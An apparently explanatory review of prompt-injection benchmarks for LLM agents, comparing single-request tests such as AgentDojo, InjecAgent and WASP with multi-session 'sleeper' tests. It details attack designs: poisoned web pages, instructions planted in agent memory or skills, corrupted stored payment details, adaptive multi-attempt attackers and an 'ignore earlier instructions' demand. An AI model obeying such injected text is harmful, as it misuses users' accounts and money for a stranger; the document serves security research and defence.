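# Benchmarks for agent safety against injected content: single-interaction and multi-session tests compared

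## What is tested when an agent reads content written by an attacker?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out a person's request by letting a language model choose steps such as searching the web, opening a file, sending an email or making a payment. Much of what the agent reads comes from strangers. Anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or share a document can place text there that targets the agent rather than the human reader. If the agent acts on that text, the stranger has used the user's accounts and acted in the user's name. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they have built benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule) to measure how often it works.

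Most of these benchmarks stop testing when the agent finishes the request during which it read the attacker's text, called injected content. Newer benchmarks run longer. Some check whether the agent saves the injected content and does harm with it on a later request, while others give the attacker many tries. The same agent can pass one kind of test and fail another.

### The agent loop

The *Running agents* page in the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit describes a loop that is typical of such systems. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the user's request to the model. The model produces either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends all of it back to the model. Researchers call the tool's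 result an observation. An agent might go through the loop twice to look up a delivery time and twenty times to plan a trip. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions on, for example, a web page or a bank account.

An attacker can reach an agent through the content it reads because the application appends that content to the user's request, and the model receives both as one stretch of text. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) defines the prompt in such an application as an instruction joined to data, which often comes from the internet. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts this with databases, which had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into forms that expected a name or an address. Parameterised queries fixed it by sending the command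 and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never read the input as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, wherever they came from. The NCSC thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

People who design agents do distinguish between the two kinds of text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) labels the prompt trusted and everything from outside untrusted, including retrieved documents, web pages and the results of tool calls. Its example is an employer who asks an LLM to assess a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to recommend them, perhaps in white text on a white background. The employer would see at once that instructions in a CV shouldn't be followed, but the model has to infer this. Developers can train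 or prompt models to do so more reliably, but *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for attacks within one request, describes the available techniques as not foolproof.

### The attacker is a third party

Early work on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described an attacker who targets the user instead, by putting text where the application is likely to fetch it. This attacker has no direct access to the application, so they cannot type into the conversation, change the agent's code or rewrite its stored notes. They control only some content, and the attack depends on the agent reading it.

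The same limit usually holds when the attack involves storage. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can manipulate outside content but has no direct access to the memory store, so the agent has to do the saving itself. Some benchmarks give the attacker more access. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the attacker enter text as a user, and *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes cases in which the malicious instruction is in the task itself, under the name of a collaborator with few privileges. These cases are reasonable to test, but their success rates don't measure what an attacker can do through a web page alone.

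### Interactions, sessions and persistent state

An interaction is everything an agent does to serve one user request, however many tool calls that takes. The definition follows Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, who built a benchmark for attacks that span two or more requests. In their notation, interaction $t$ has a request $x_t$, a stock of saved information $s_t$ that the agent brings with it, and a sequence $g_t$ of actions and observations. The three together form the history $h_t$. When the interaction ends, the system updates what it has saved:

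$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, h_t)$$

The agent's designers choose what the function $f$ does. It might append the whole exchange to the conversation, write a note, or edit a procedure. Because $h_t$ contains the observations, and an attacker may have written one of them, $f$ is also how injected content can persist after the request that brought it in.

"Turn" is a more ambiguous word for the same unit. OpenAI's documentation uses it for a whole exchange with the user, but its "max_turns" setting limits the number of model calls within that exchange. A ten-turn test could therefore mean ten user requests or one request with ten model calls.

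A session is a series of interactions that share one conversation history. OpenAI's toolkit loads the earlier messages before each run, stores the new ones afterwards, and keeps conversations with different identifiers separate. Starting a new session removes the old conversation from the model's view, but other information may remain.

An agent's persistent state is what it carries from one interaction to later ones. This can include conversation history, memory, and skills, which are reusable written procedures that the agent consults for a type of task and may be able to edit. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes the memory of hosted chatbots, where the platform manages a set of remembered facts about the user, from that of agents that keep files of project notes, preferences and rules of behaviour for future sessions. An agent tends to trust these files because they normally hold information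 its user wanted it to have.

Researchers disagree about whether conversation history belongs on this list. Li and colleagues include it because it passes from one request to the next. Xie and colleagues exclude it because they define persistent state as what survives the end of a session. If an agent reads a malicious page and does the harm two requests later in the same conversation, Li and colleagues would count that as an attack across interactions, while Xie and colleagues would class it with ordinary single-session attacks.

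### One supplier, two tests

In a hypothetical case, a small firm uses an agent for its office work and buys paper from a merchant called Hallam. An attacker has edited a page on Hallam's website to show the attacker's bank account instead of Hallam's.

On Monday the user asks the agent to look up Hallam's delivery times and update the firm's record of the supplier. The agent fetches the page, and the observation contains the delivery times and the false account number. The agent writes both into its memory and reports back. On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks it to pay Hallam's invoice to the saved account. The agent looks up the number, calls the payment tool, and reports that it has paid.

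Test A checks whether money moves during Monday's request, and the agent passes because none does. Test B keeps the agent's memory until Thursday and checks where the payment goes. The agent fails this test because the payment goes to the attacker.

The agent was the same in both tests. It did what the user asked on both days, and Thursday's request was harmless in itself. Li and colleagues call Monday's step planting and Thursday's step the trigger, and their formal definition closely fits the example. Let $U(h_t)$ be 1 if the attacker reaches the goal during interaction $t$ and 0 if not. A stored attack requires $U(h_t) = 0$ in the planting interaction and $U(h_t) = 1$ in a later one. A clean result on Monday is therefore no evidence of safety against this kind of attack, because the definition requires that result.

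Li and colleagues also point out that such an attack is hard to catch because the observations the agent receives while serving the later request contain nothing hostile, so a filter that inspects only those observations will miss it. Xie and colleagues compare the pattern to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone leaves malicious code in, say, a website's comment section and the code runs when another visitor opens the page. In both cases the damage can happen long after the attacker has left. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a version with a longer wait, in which an instruction stays in the agent's memory through many routine sessions until the user brings up something sensitive.

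Wang and colleagues published a case similar to the Hallam case. An expense record lists one company as the recipient of a reimbursement. An imported note contains an instruction to name a different company in future summaries, and the agent stores this as a rule. Someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary and gets a complete one with the wrong recipient. This agent stored an instruction about how to behave (a stored instruction), whereas the firm's agent in the Hallam case stored a wrong value (a corrupted stored fact) and needed no instruction to misuse it.

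If Hallam's doctored page stayed online during Test B, the agent might fetch it again on Thursday, and nobody could tell whether the harm came from memory or from a second reading. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the attack content before the second session and keep the attacker's value out of the request that starts it.

In Test A, a bare account number gives an agent no reason to pay anybody on Monday, so passing would mean little. The usual remedy is to give Test A its own attack, with an instruction to act before finishing the current request. Li and colleagues do this in their direct baseline, which tests the same harmful goal within the interaction where the agent reads the injected content. This makes the comparison fairer, but Tests A and B then differ in the wording of the attack as well as in when the harm occurs.

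Passing B does not guarantee passing A, either. An agent with no memory might pay a bill immediately because a page demanded it. On Thursday, it would have nothing saved and would have to ask the user for the account number.

### Attack success rate

Nearly all these benchmarks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues, for instance, pair each user task with an attacker's goal and report the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the malicious action. The ASR depends as much on the attack and the rule for success as on the agent.

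In the Hallam case, an attack might succeed if the page includes a forged notice about a change of bank, but fail if it gives only the false number. The same model might do better in a harness that makes a human confirm every new payee. The result also depends on how success is defined. If the agent enters the false number in the payment form but then stops to ask the user for approval, the attack has succeeded if the test checks the form, but failed if it checks whether money reached the attacker's account. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final deliverable or decision adopts the attacker's value, not if the agent merely mentions it, or quotes it and rejects it.

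The ASR also depends on which runs are counted. Suppose that in 100 runs of Test B, the agent saves the false account 40 times and later pays it in 30 of those runs. The ASR is 30% over all runs and 75% over the runs in which the agent saved the account. For their main figures, Li and colleagues count all runs, while Wang and colleagues count only those in which the injected content was stored. Both methods are legitimate, but the first measures the whole attack and the second only its last part.

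Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. They liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Even if both numbers are accurate, the difference between them does not show which treatment works better.

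### Three meanings of "multi-turn"

The problem gets worse once a test covers more than one exchange, because papers use "multi-turn" and "cross-session" for at least three different designs.

In the first, the attacker remembers and the agent does not. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let an attacking LLM try up to 15 times. After each attempt it sees the agent's response and the scorer's feedback and can change its approach, while the agent starts afresh every time. The attack counts as a success if any one attempt gets through. Part of the effect of such a design is plain arithmetic. If each attempt works with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

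$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

and an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt reaches 54% over 15 attempts without learning anything. Whatever the attacker does learn comes on top of that.

The second design uses one long conversation, all of which the agent can see. Jain and colleagues cite Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and escalates step by step. The attacker in such a test usually speaks to the model directly, in the user's place. The test measures the risk of gradual persuasion, in which earlier answers make later ones easier to obtain.

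The third design is Test B. The attacker may act only once, and the agent's own storage does the rest.

| Design | What the attacker carries forward | What the agent carries forward | In the Hallam case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Earlier attempts and the agent's responses | Nothing | The attacker rewrites the page 15 times, and a fresh agent reads each version |
| Long conversation | The conversation so far | The conversation so far | Someone posing as Hallam's accountant chats with the agent until it agrees to a new account |
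| Stored content | Possibly nothing | Conversation history, memory or skills | The agent saves the false account on Monday and pays it on Thursday |

The label "cross-session" can mean opposite things. Jain and colleagues use it for the first design, in which the agent carries nothing from one session to the next. Xie and colleagues call an attack cross-session only if something in the agent's persistent state survives between sessions. An agent with no memory could still lose to Jain and colleagues' attacker but would be immune to the attack that Xie and colleagues define.

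## What do single-interaction benchmarks measure, and what can a low score hide?

AgentDojo is a single-interaction benchmark, like Test A in the Hallam case. Much of the evidence on how well recent models resist injected content comes from it.

### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote four simulated applications: an office suite with email, a calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each holds made-up data, such as an inbox or a list of past payments, and gives the agent tools to read or change it. An application's state is the data it holds at a given moment.

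In a banking test case, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account.

1. The benchmark's code puts the application in its starting state and inserts the attack text at a placeholder. The placeholders sit in data that an outsider could realistically write and that the agent has to read to do the user's task, so the attack text reaches the agent inside a tool's output.
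2. The agent receives the user's request and chooses its own tool calls until it gives a final answer.
3. One function looks at the answer, and at the state before and after the run, to see whether the agent did the user's task. Another checks whether the agent met the attacker's goal, for instance by looking for a payment to the attacker's account.

Some other benchmarks use an LLM to score results. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to because the LLM judge would also have to read the attack text, and an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

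They report three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The third is the ASR, which they call targeted ASR. The last two can add up to less than 100%, because the agent may complete neither task. They can add up to more if utility under attack includes every completed user task, whatever else the agent did, as it does in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). That paper reports a utility under attack of 50% and an ASR of 58% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so in at least 8% of cases the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

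The 2024 version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every goal in the same application, which gives 40 × 6 cases for the office suite, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank, or 629 in all. Version 1.2.1 has 949 cases. Many of these cases share a goal, so a model that always refuses one goal in the office suite passes 40 cases at once.

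The scores in the original paper are now out of date. Even the best models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack present. More capable models also tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task.

The design of these benchmarks has stayed useful longer than their scores, because the same task can run with and without the attack, or with and without a defence, while everything else stays fixed. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) used this design to test whether an agent is less likely to obey injected text if the harness shows it every tool output as a picture of the text. They combined 130 AgentDojo pairs with seven fixed attack wordings and ran all 910 combinations both as text and as pictures on each of ten models. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro,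 the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 83.1% with text to 41.5% with pictures. Another team can repeat the experiment and score it without reading thousands of transcripts. Zhang and colleagues also hired seven human experts to attack four of the models, which took 144 hours and cost about $20,000.

### InjecAgent and WASP

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024), built a few months before AgentDojo, is a simpler test with no running application. Each case starts as if the agent had already fetched some content, such as a product review containing an attacker's instruction, and the test scores what the agent does next. If the attacker wants direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, the attack succeeds when the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. Stealing data takes two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send it to the attacker, and GPT-4 makes up the data that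 the first call returns. The test combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases.

This setup takes little compute, but the agent never has to find the content, plan its work or finish the user's task, so there is no utility score. The main attack success rate (ASR) excludes invalid outputs, such as those in the wrong format. This sensibly avoids mistaking a broken agent for a safe one, but two models' scores can then be based on different sets of cases.

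InjecAgent also shows how quickly a fixed attack can become less effective. In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4 carried out the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. When Zhan and colleagues added a standard demand to ignore all earlier instructions before the attacker's instruction, the figure rose to 47%. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the benchmark on GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 8.3% without the demand and 3.8% with it, so an attacker today would leave it out. They suspect that the demand now makes the attack look too obviously malicious.

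*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that click and type their way through web pages. It runs on working copies of two sites, the software platform GitLab and a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker has the powers of an ordinary member, who can post an issue or a comment but can't change the page layout or edit what other people wrote. The attacker's goals include deleting the user's project, gaining access to it, and changing the email address on the user's account.

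WASP reports two success rates. The intermediate rate counts runs in which the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, and the end-to-end rate counts runs in which the attacker got what they wanted. Evtimov and colleagues found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the end-to-end rate was much lower because the agents often weren't capable enough to complete the attacker's goal. They call this "security by incompetence". Later papers don't always distinguish the two rates. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for attack success rates of 16% to 86% without mentioning that the higher figure is for partial success.

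### Scores of 2025 and 2026 models

Zhang and colleagues' results are a good guide to how recent models do on AgentDojo. In the table, the first column of figures gives the ASR for the seven fixed attacks, and a pair counts as a success for the attacker if any of the seven works. The last column is for a much larger pool of attacks, which people and programs developed by watching how models responded. It covers only six of the models and only the banking tasks. The GPT models are from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI, while Kimi and Qwen are Chinese models.

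| Model | ASR, seven fixed attacks | User tasks completed under attack | ASR, pooled adaptive attacks (banking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 90.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 92.7% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 70.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.6% | 50.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% | 87.1% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 84.7% | 77.8% |
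| Qwen3.6-plus | 60.8% | 88.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 77.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 63.8% | 100.0% |

Success rates for the fixed attacks vary widely between models, and capability no longer predicts them as it did in 2024. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 complete more than 90% of the user tasks and almost never do what the attacker wants. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also capable, but the attacks succeed on 83% of the pairs.

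Developers publish AgentDojo scores too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives an ASR of 0.33, or 33%. It doesn't name the attack or the benchmark version, or give the share of user tasks the agent completed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes AgentDojo's attackers as malicious tools and users, although the user in AgentDojo is harmless.

The 33% is very close to the 32.3% that Zhang and colleagues found for Grok 4.3, but the similarity means little because scores depend so much on the way of counting. In the same paper, Kimi-K2.6 has an AgentDojo ASR of 50.8% in the table, but only 3.3% where Zhang and colleagues average over three of the seven attacks on a set of banking and office tasks. The tasks differ as well, so the counting rule doesn't explain the whole gap.

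Models trained to resist prompt injection can also score low. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B in several ways and tested it on all 949 pairs with one well-known attack. The ASR was 5.5% after training with an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, and 4.7% after training with their own method, SecOPD.

### When the attacks are too weak

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence and came to doubt the benchmarks. Their defence, the Sanitizer, is a second LLM that sits between the tools and the agent. It receives the user's request and each tool output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection. They used the same prompt for it on every benchmark. On AgentDojo, it cut GPT-4o's attack success rate from 58% to zero and raised utility under attack from 50% to 69%. The attack success rate was also zero or nearly zero on InjecAgent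 and on a customer-service benchmark to which they had added attacks.

If a defence this simple gets a perfect score, either the problem is easier than people thought or the attacks are weak. To find out which, the researchers attacked the Slack part of AgentDojo in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one had failed. They first used a standard AgentDojo attack. They then tried seven wordings that present the injection as harmless information about the data, sometimes with an obvious attack beside it as a decoy. Finally, an LLM that knew how the defence worked rewrote the attack over ten rounds. The Sanitizer's attack success rate (ASR) was zero after the first stage, 12.5% after the second and 30% after the third. The ASR for PromptArmor, another LLM-based filter, rose from 8% to 75.5%, although its published ASR on AgentDojo as a whole was 0.47%.

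The Sanitizer seems to be a better filter than PromptArmor, but its perfect score depended a lot on the attacks used. The two filters are 8 points apart on the standard attack and more than 45 points apart on the full sequence.

Peng and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD score within a point of each other on AgentDojo. Peng and colleagues also tested both on SEP, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, using an attacking LLM that they trained separately against each model and allowed ten tries per case. The attacker succeeded on 94% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 9% against SecOPD. SEP doesn't test tool use, so we can't infer from the 94% how often better attacks would succeed against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo. But the gap on SEP makes it hard to believe that the two models are about equally safe, as a reader would conclude from the AgentDojo scores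 alone.

Zhang and colleagues' table makes the comparison within AgentDojo. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks almost as safe as GPT-5.5 under the seven fixed attacks, with 1.5% against 0.8%. Under the pooled attacks it falls on nearly every pair, while GPT-5.5 falls on about a fifth. The pool includes attacks from human experts, from an LLM that searched for good wordings, and from a model trained to write short additions to an attack. Zhang and colleagues replayed all of them against all six models, and one success was enough for a pair to count. The last column is therefore close to a worst case, and part of the rise comes from the sheer number of attempts. (They say that every model faced the same 45 pairs, but four of the six percentages are only possible with 42. The difference is too small to matter here.)

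Government testers had seen this problem with an earlier model. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply when testers developed new attacks for it. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the rate rose from 11% to 81%.

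### When the test case is faulty

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found mistakes in the benchmarks. In some AgentDojo cases, the attack text replaces data that the agent needs. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the items and amounts. The benchmark's code records a failure even if the agent ignores the attack or a defence removes the injection, because the agent still doesn't have the amounts it needs to pay the bill.

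The checks on the user's task can also be too rigid. In one case, the user wants the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The code checks that the colleague's inbox has exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails, even though the colleague has the summary.

These two faults make agents look less useful under attack than they are. Fixing them raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%. They don't explain why so many defences have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, so the weak attacks are the more serious criticism when interpreting a low ASR.

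A faulty test can also raise the ASR. Agent Security Bench, another benchmark that Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined, counts an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool that the attacker controls. But the benchmark's code adds those tools to the agent's selection even when it hasn't chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, GPT-4o's ASR dropped from 74% to 9%. They recommend that researchers stop using scores from Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, and use a corrected version of AgentDojo.

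### When the agent does nothing

An agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that an existing injection detector brought GPT-4o close to this on the customer-service benchmark. The detector cut the agent's ASR from 56% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks completed with no attack present from 52% to 7%. The same detector did well on InjecAgent, which has no utility score to show such a drop.

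With its default system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero in Zhang and colleagues' AgentDojo trials. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the instructions left out some detail. For their experiments, they therefore gave it an "autonomy prompt", which tells the agent that it has enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification.

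With the autonomy prompt, the seven fixed attacks succeeded on 2 of 130 pairs, an ASR of 1.5%. This was a small change, so the agent's habit of putting things off was not hiding a serious weakness to those attacks. The pooled attacks succeeded on 97.6% of the banking pairs, but they were also run with the autonomy prompt, so that figure doesn't show how the agent would have done if it had been free to ask.

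Asking the user can protect against an attack, since the user may notice that something is wrong. But AgentDojo has no user who can reply, so when the agent asks a question, the run ends and the attack counts as failed. This happens whether the agent was suspicious or would have gone ahead once it had the missing detail. In the Hallam case, an agent that read the doctored page and asked how much to pay into the new account would pass Test A, even though the attacker would get the money if the user replied with an amount.

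Zhan and colleagues had run into the same problem while writing InjecAgent. About 30% of their draft attacks left out something the harmful tool required, such as the currency in an order to sell Bitcoin. The agent had to ask for it, so the attack failed for reasons unrelated to the agent's resistance. Zhan's team filled in the missing details, whereas Zhang's team changed the agent's prompt. Both changes make the ASR a better measure of whether the agent obeys injected text, but less useful for predicting what would happen to a user whose agent does stop and ask.

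### Strict and relaxed success

Zhang and colleagues scored their AgentDojo runs under two rules. The strict rule is the benchmark's own check, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal. If the agent tries to send the attacker money but gets the account number wrong, the attack fails under the strict rule. The relaxed rule also counts attempts, such as a call to the right tool with wrong or incomplete details.

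The two rules give the same ASR for six of the ten models. The largest difference is for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose ASR rises from 90.0% under the strict rule to 95.4% under the relaxed one. Few attacks failed because the agent attempted them and made a mistake, so "security by incompetence" explains little about AgentDojo scores in 2026. The contrast with WASP is loose because WASP's intermediate rate counts an agent as soon as it deviates from its task, which can be well before it attempts anything harmful.

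The choice of rule matters a little more when the harness shows the agent pictures of text. GPT-5.4 mini's ASR is then 7.7% under the strict rule and 12.3% under the relaxed one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes misread the details it needs. If so, the strict rule counts some attacks as blocked when the agent was willing to carry them out but got the details wrong. Neither rule detects cases where the agent stops to ask the user before calling the harmful tool, because both count only tool calls.

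## How is an attack tested across two requests, and how much higher is its success rate?

Li and colleagues tested each harmful goal in their benchmark both within one request and across two, so the success rates can be compared. They call the stored, two-request version a sleeper attack.

### What counts as a stored attack

Li and colleagues treat the language model as a probability distribution over the agent's possible next actions. This distribution depends on the agent's earlier interactions, the current request, the information the agent has saved, and what it has done and seen so far while serving that request.

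In a direct attack, the agent has just seen the attacker's text when it picks its next action, and the harm follows within the same interaction. In a stored attack, the text reaches a later request through the saved information or the earlier conversation. With "adv" marking anything that the attacker's text has contaminated, the planting interaction has to satisfy

$$s^{\text{adv}}_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, h^{\text{adv}}_t), \qquad U(h^{\text{adv}}_t) = 0$$

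and a later interaction, which starts with a harmless request, has to satisfy

$$U(h^{\text{adv}}_{t+k}) = 1$$

As before, $f$ updates what the agent has saved and $U$ marks harm. $k$ is the number of requests from planting to harm. In the Hallam case, $k$ is 1 if the firm pays the merchant on its next request, and 4 if it makes three other requests first.

The condition $U = 0$ makes sense only if it means that the attacker doesn't have the money or the data yet. Li and colleagues define an interaction as unsafe if the agent departs from the user's task, relies on false information, or breaks a safety or privacy constraint. Taken literally, this would make many planting interactions unsafe. In the memory and skill tests, the user asks for something ordinary, while the injected content tells the agent to save a note and not mention it. An agent that saves the note has already departed from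 the user's task.

### Three ways to use the delay

An attacker can store an instruction for the agent to follow later, which Li and colleagues call latent instruction planting. In their example, the next time the agent uses its email tool, it looks up the user's balance on the payment service Venmo and emails it to the attacker. To write such an instruction, the attacker has to know all the details the agent will need.

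The attacker often won't know details the attack needs, such as an account number or the location of a file. In the missing-information attack (proactive information elicitation), a stored instruction leaves out these details and makes the agent ask the user for them before acting. For example, Hallam's doctored page might plant an instruction to empty the firm's savings account, whose number the attacker doesn't have. On Thursday the agent asks the user to confirm the number, gives a routine-sounding reason, and makes the transfer.

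The attacker can also corrupt a stored fact (persistent information corruption) without leaving any instructions for later. The injected content gets the agent to overwrite a value it already holds, such as the supplier's account number. To make the agent need this value, Li and colleagues leave only that detail out of the later request and refer to it as the saved or default one, as in "pay Hallam's invoice to the saved account".

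A stored instruction, with or without gaps, works only if the agent does something on Thursday that the user didn't ask for, whereas a corrupted fact works if the agent does what the user asked.

### From 474 cases to 1,896

Li and colleagues used language models to write much of the benchmark. They first chose one of six types of harm, such as unauthorised payments or leaks of financial data, and a set of suitable tools. An LLM then wrote a harmful goal of that type and a later request that is harmless in itself but would trigger the attack. For the interaction that plants the attack, they adapted user requests from InjecAgent, which lead the agent to fetch content that an outsider could have written. They combined these parts using templates.

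Li and colleagues excluded cases in which the harmful task couldn't be completed even when the user asked for it outright. This removes goals that are impossible with the tools provided, but not all of the "security by incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues found in WASP, since a weak model can still fail at a task that a stronger one could do.

They ended up with 474 base cases: 162 stored instructions, 162 missing-information attacks and 150 corrupted facts. Each case comes in four versions:

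- **Direct baseline.** The injected content tells the agent to carry out the harmful goal before it finishes the current request.
- **Conversation history.** The injected content stays in the conversation, and the agent meets it again when it serves the next request.
- **Memory.** The injected content gets the agent to save a note, which it can look up later.
- **Skills.** The injected content gets the agent to add the attacker's text to one of its written procedures.

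Each of the 474 cases has four versions, which makes 1,896 instances. Seven models each ran every instance once, for a total of 13,272 runs. As with AgentDojo's 949 pairs, the number of instances overstates the variety, because it counts each of the 474 attacks four times.

The benchmark uses ToolEmu, an environment with 330 simulated tools, in which an LLM makes up what each tool returns. That LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, is instructed to simulate dangerous actions faithfully and to let calls succeed where possible, so a payment goes through without a bank querying it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real services may ask for confirmation or limit what an agent can do, and they don't present their results as an estimate of how often deployed agents come to harm.

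DeepSeek-V3.2 also simulates the user when the agent asks for missing details. The simulated user usually answers, but gives only what the agent asks for. If the attack needs an account number and a date and the agent asks only for the number, the date stays missing. Real users would sometimes refuse or get suspicious, so the missing-information results measure how readily the agent asks for such details and uses them when the user is unusually trusting.

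### What happens in one run

Suppose the goal is to get private data out by way of a note in memory.

1. The user makes the first request. The agent fetches some content, and the attacker's text comes back in the tool's output.
2. The agent saves the attacker's note, or doesn't, and completes the request.
3. The user makes a second, harmless request in the same session.
4. The agent looks through its memory, finds the note, and may act on it.
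5. A program checks the record of tool calls against the rule for this case.

Li and colleagues found LLM judges too unreliable for scoring these attacks, so they gave each case its own hard-coded rule. One memory attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the instruction, retrieves it during the later request, looks up the private data, and emails it to the attacker's address, in that order. Zhang and colleagues used a similar strict rule on AgentDojo, without the saving and retrieving steps.

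In the main test, the second request immediately follows the first in the same conversation. In the memory and skill versions, the model can therefore normally still see the original injected content when it handles the second request. The scoring rule confirms that the agent wrote the note and read it back, but not that it would have acted on the note alone.

### The success rates

The seven models are Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and three Chinese models, Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They vary widely in age, with Llama 3.3 dating from December 2024 and GPT-5.4 from March 2026. No Claude model is included.

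The table gives each model's attack success rate (ASR) in percent. "Direct" is the baseline, and "later" is the average over conversation history, memory and skills.

| Model | Stored instruction, direct | Stored instruction, later | Missing information, direct | Missing information, later | Corrupted fact, direct | Corrupted fact, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | 60.1 | 1.2 | 66.7 | 27.3 | 79.1 |
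| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 51.0 | 1.2 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 42.4 | 0.6 | 62.6 | 21.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1 | 24.3 | 0.0 | 27.4 | 2.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.1 | 22.4 | 0.6 | 25.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 36.4 |
| **Mean** | **8.8** | **32.8** | **0.5** | **32.1** | **14.1** | **56.1** |

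On average, the later attack's success rate is higher than the direct attack's by 24 percentage points for stored instructions, 32 for missing information and 42 for corrupted facts. The later attack has a higher average success rate for every model and every strategy.

These averages are higher than the ones in the paper because Li and colleagues' "Avg." columns include the direct baseline along with the three places of storage. Averaged over the seven models, those columns come to 26.8% for stored instructions, 24.2% for missing information and 45.6% for corrupted facts. Comparing these figures with the direct rates understates the gap, because they already include those rates. Li and colleagues also summarize the stored-instruction result as a rise from 11.1% to 39.9%, where the second number is for the worst of the three places of storage. Neither number quite matches the per-model results,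 which give 8.8% and 39.2%.

Corrupted facts work best, and Li and colleagues think this is because the later request looks like ordinary personalised service. The agent finds a saved value and uses it, as it normally should. I expect better-trained models to help less here than with stored instructions, because the second request contains nothing for a model to refuse.

The increase for missing information, from 0.5% to 32.1%, looks the most dramatic but is the hardest to interpret. The few direct attacks that succeeded did so when an agent guessed the missing value from the injected text. This suggests that most direct attacks failed because they lacked details, as many of InjecAgent's draft attacks did, so the 0.5% rate is weak evidence that the models resisted the attacks.

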